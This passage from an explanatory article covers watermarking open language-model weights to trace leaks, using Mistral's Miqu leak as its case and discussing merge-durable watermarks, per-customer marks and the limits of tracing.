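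Merging is a particular problem for text watermarks. In *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging*, Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to keep its watermark detectable after a merge by simulating one at every training step. With SLERP, the method used to make the first Midnight-Miqu, this raised detection by an average of 25 percentage points over ordinary training. Fine-tuning remained a weakness, and detection fell from about 98 per cent to between 15 and 25 per cent on the subject of the fine-tuning.

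### What is known of Miqu's watermark

Mensch mentioned a watermark when he blamed a customer's employee for the Miqu leak, but he didn't say what the mark was or whether it had identified the customer. VentureBeat and The Decoder reported the remark without explaining it further, and Mistral is not known to have commented on the watermark since.

A per-customer mark would explain how Mistral found the source within days, since comparing a file with a list of patterns takes little time. But Mistral had given the model to only "a few selected customers", so it might have identified the source from its records alone. Perhaps only one customer had received a quantized version, or the employee had confessed.

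A per-customer mark is still more likely. Mistral could recognise its own model by comparing the weights, so it had little need for a mark that only identified the model's maker. A mark that distinguished customers' copies would have been more useful, though this is only an inference from what Mistral needed.

If Mistral used something like the correlation scheme, any of miqudev's three files would have been enough to identify the customer, including the one at about 3 bits per weight. Many derivatives would have kept the mark too. The frankenmerges contain whole layers of Miqu, and an equal merge with another descendant of Llama 2 would have kept the mark at about half strength. Hobbyists who had only the leaked file couldn't have checked for a mark, because a secret pattern of small changes looks like ordinary variation in the weights.

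### What tracing can't do

To trace a leak to a customer, a developer has to mark each customer's copy differently before sending it out. If the copies are identical, tests of descent can show which model leaked, but not whose copy it was. NovelAI's customers had never received its weights, so customer watermarks would not have helped identify the intruder. The company could have marked the copies on its own servers, but that would have shown only which server the files came from.

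Even a perfect match identifies only the customer's account. The file may have come from an employee, a contractor or an intruder in the customer's network, and access logs and interviews might establish which. The developer also holds every pattern, so an accused customer could claim that the developer made up the evidence afterwards. The developer can guard against this by giving an independent party a hash of each pattern before sending out the copies.

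Separate copies also create a practical problem because their checksums differ. Customers can no longer check a download against one published list, as people did with LLaMA. The developer has to supply a checksum for each copy, and customers who compare checksums will discover that their files differ.

The threat of being identified may discourage a customer from leaking a model, but tracing can't retrieve a model that has already leaked. Miqu stayed online long after Mensch attributed the leak to a customer's employee.
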